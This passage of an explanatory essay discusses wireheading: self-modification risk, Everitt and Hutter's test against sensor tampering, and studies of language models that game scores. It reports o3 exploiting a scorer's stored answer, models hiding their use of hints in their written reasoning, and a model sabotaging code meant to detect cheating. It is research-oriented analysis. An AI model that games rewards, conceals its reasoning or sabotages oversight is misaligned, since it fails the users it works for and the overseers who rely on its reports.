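Yampolskiy doubts that even such a machine would be safe, because it would have to predict the effects of changing itself, and no machine can do this perfectly. He supposes that it gets 99 per cent of these predictions right, so that one self-modification decision in 100 is wrong. Because a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon as it was turned on.

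The 99 per cent is an assumption and not a measurement, and the calculation applies an error rate for one kind of decision to decisions of every kind. A machine might make a trillion decisions about chess moves for each decision about its own goals. If it makes *n* decisions about changing itself, and the errors are independent,

*probability of no error = 0.99ⁿ*

With a 1 per cent error rate per decision, the chance of making no mistakes is about 90 per cent for 10 decisions, 37 per cent for 100 and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. A machine with this error rate could therefore last a while only if it rarely changed itself. To have a 99 per cent chance of making a million changes without a mistake, it would need an error rate of about one in 100 million.

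Not every error corrupts the machine's goals. The machine may wrongly reject a harmless improvement, or accept a change that only slows it down. It can also refuse risky changes. Suppose a change would gain 1 unit if it worked and lose 1,000 if it corrupted the goal. With a 1 per cent risk of corruption, the expected value is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so the machine should refuse. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Yampolskiy objects that in real life Gandhi would not know what the pill did, but not knowing is a good reason to refuse it.

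Yampolskiy's objection still has some force, because a mistake about goals can be hard to undo. Once a machine has changed its goal, it evaluates everything by the new one, including whether to change back. It may also underestimate the risk of a change that looks safe. The essay *The Wirehead Problem* acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proved that real systems will keep stable goals once they can modify themselves. Omohundro's argument gives a machine a reason to avoid wireheading but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

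Hibbard notes that a machine with a bad model of the world would fail in simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Such mistakes also don't fit Heinisch's definition well, because a machine that damages its goals by accident creates a gap without systematically exploiting it.

### A test the machine can apply

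*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a formal test that a machine could use to detect a gap between its rewards and its true utility. The machine does not know its true utility function and has to learn it from the rewards it receives. The danger is that it will tamper with the sensor that reports those rewards.

The machine has two sets of beliefs. *B(r | s)* is the probability that its sensor will show reward *r* if the world is in state *s*. *C(r | s)* is the probability that the true utility function gives that state a value of *r*. The machine may take an action only if, for every state that the action might lead to and every possible reward,

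*B(r | s) = C(r | s)*

In other words, it must expect its sensor to show each reward exactly as often as it thinks the reward would be deserved.

One of their examples, slightly embellished, concerns a chess machine that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its owner wants it to play well, so that a loss is worth −1, and a 1/3 chance that he enjoys beating it, so that a loss is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 either way. The machine can also fix its sensor so that it always shows 1. If it loses, its beliefs are:

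| | Probability of −1 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the loss is really worth** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **What an untouched sensor will show** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **What the fixed sensor will show** | 0 | 1 |

Without the constraint, the machine would lose on purpose and rig the sensor to show a reward of 1. This would create evidence for the goal that was easier to satisfy, because the machine would conclude from the reward that its owner must enjoy beating it, and so that it had done well. It would expect a utility of 1 from this plan, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

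The constraint rules out this plan because 1 is not equal to 1/3. The machine can still lose without touching the sensor, but the expected utility of doing so is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk there should change your beliefs, but deciding to look should not, and neither should holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

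Like the felt discrepancy, this comparison of probabilities detects a mismatch without first establishing the true goal. It also works before the agent acts, just as a person's unease about the experience machine has to come before she enters the tank. But it doesn't require the agent to feel uneasy.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with five world states and four sensor conditions. A reinforcement-learning agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to actions that kept its sensor intact. The researchers had to give that agent two states in which they knew the sensor was working, so it could infer what to expect.

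A real machine would also need such a starting point, and it is unclear how to provide one for a goal like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter prove their result only for an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, and they don't say what happens if the two sets of beliefs match only approximately. The test removes the machine's incentive to deceive itself, but it doesn't stop other people from tampering with its sensor. The manager whose colleagues flatter him without his knowledge has the same problem.

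### Models that game a score

Present-day language models sometimes get high scores in ways their developers did not want, although they are built differently from Omohundro's chess machine and Everitt and Hutter's agent. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates two things that people confuse. In *reward hacking*, the agent changes the world so that its reward function gives a high score for something the designers did not intend. In *input tampering*, it changes the reward function's input so that an undesirable world appears desirable. The delusion box is an extreme case of input tampering, whereas most of the evidence about language models concerns reward hacking in a broad sense.

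METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described one example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but its program skipped the calculation and instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its approach followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. The model could therefore identify the gap when asked, but this did not prevent it from exploiting the gap. Its answers do not show that it was considering the user's intentions while it wrote the program, and they are not evidence that it felt guilty or uneasy.

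A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained models in six settings where hints pointed to wrong answers that would earn a reward. The models learned to use the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. If a model doesn't report a gap, that is only weak evidence that it cannot recognise one.

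Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. This fits Armstrong's point that the same behaviour can be wireheading relative to one goal and not another, since the effects of training seem to have depended on whether the cheating went against the model's instructions.

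Some writers see a parallel between such models and human beings. Tomasik notes that genes promote their own replication through crude rules of thumb, which people now often follow without reproducing, and he expects many simple utility functions for AI to miss their target in the same way. Quintin Pope criticised arguments of this kind in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Natural selection could change only genes, which influence how a brain learns but do not contain what it learns during a lifetime. Training directly changes the connections that produce a model's behaviour, and developers can inspect the results and intervene. Because of these differences, the human case is not a reliable guide to how often training will go wrong. But contraception shows that a process can select for one result and produce agents that pursue another, even when they understand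 what the process selected for.
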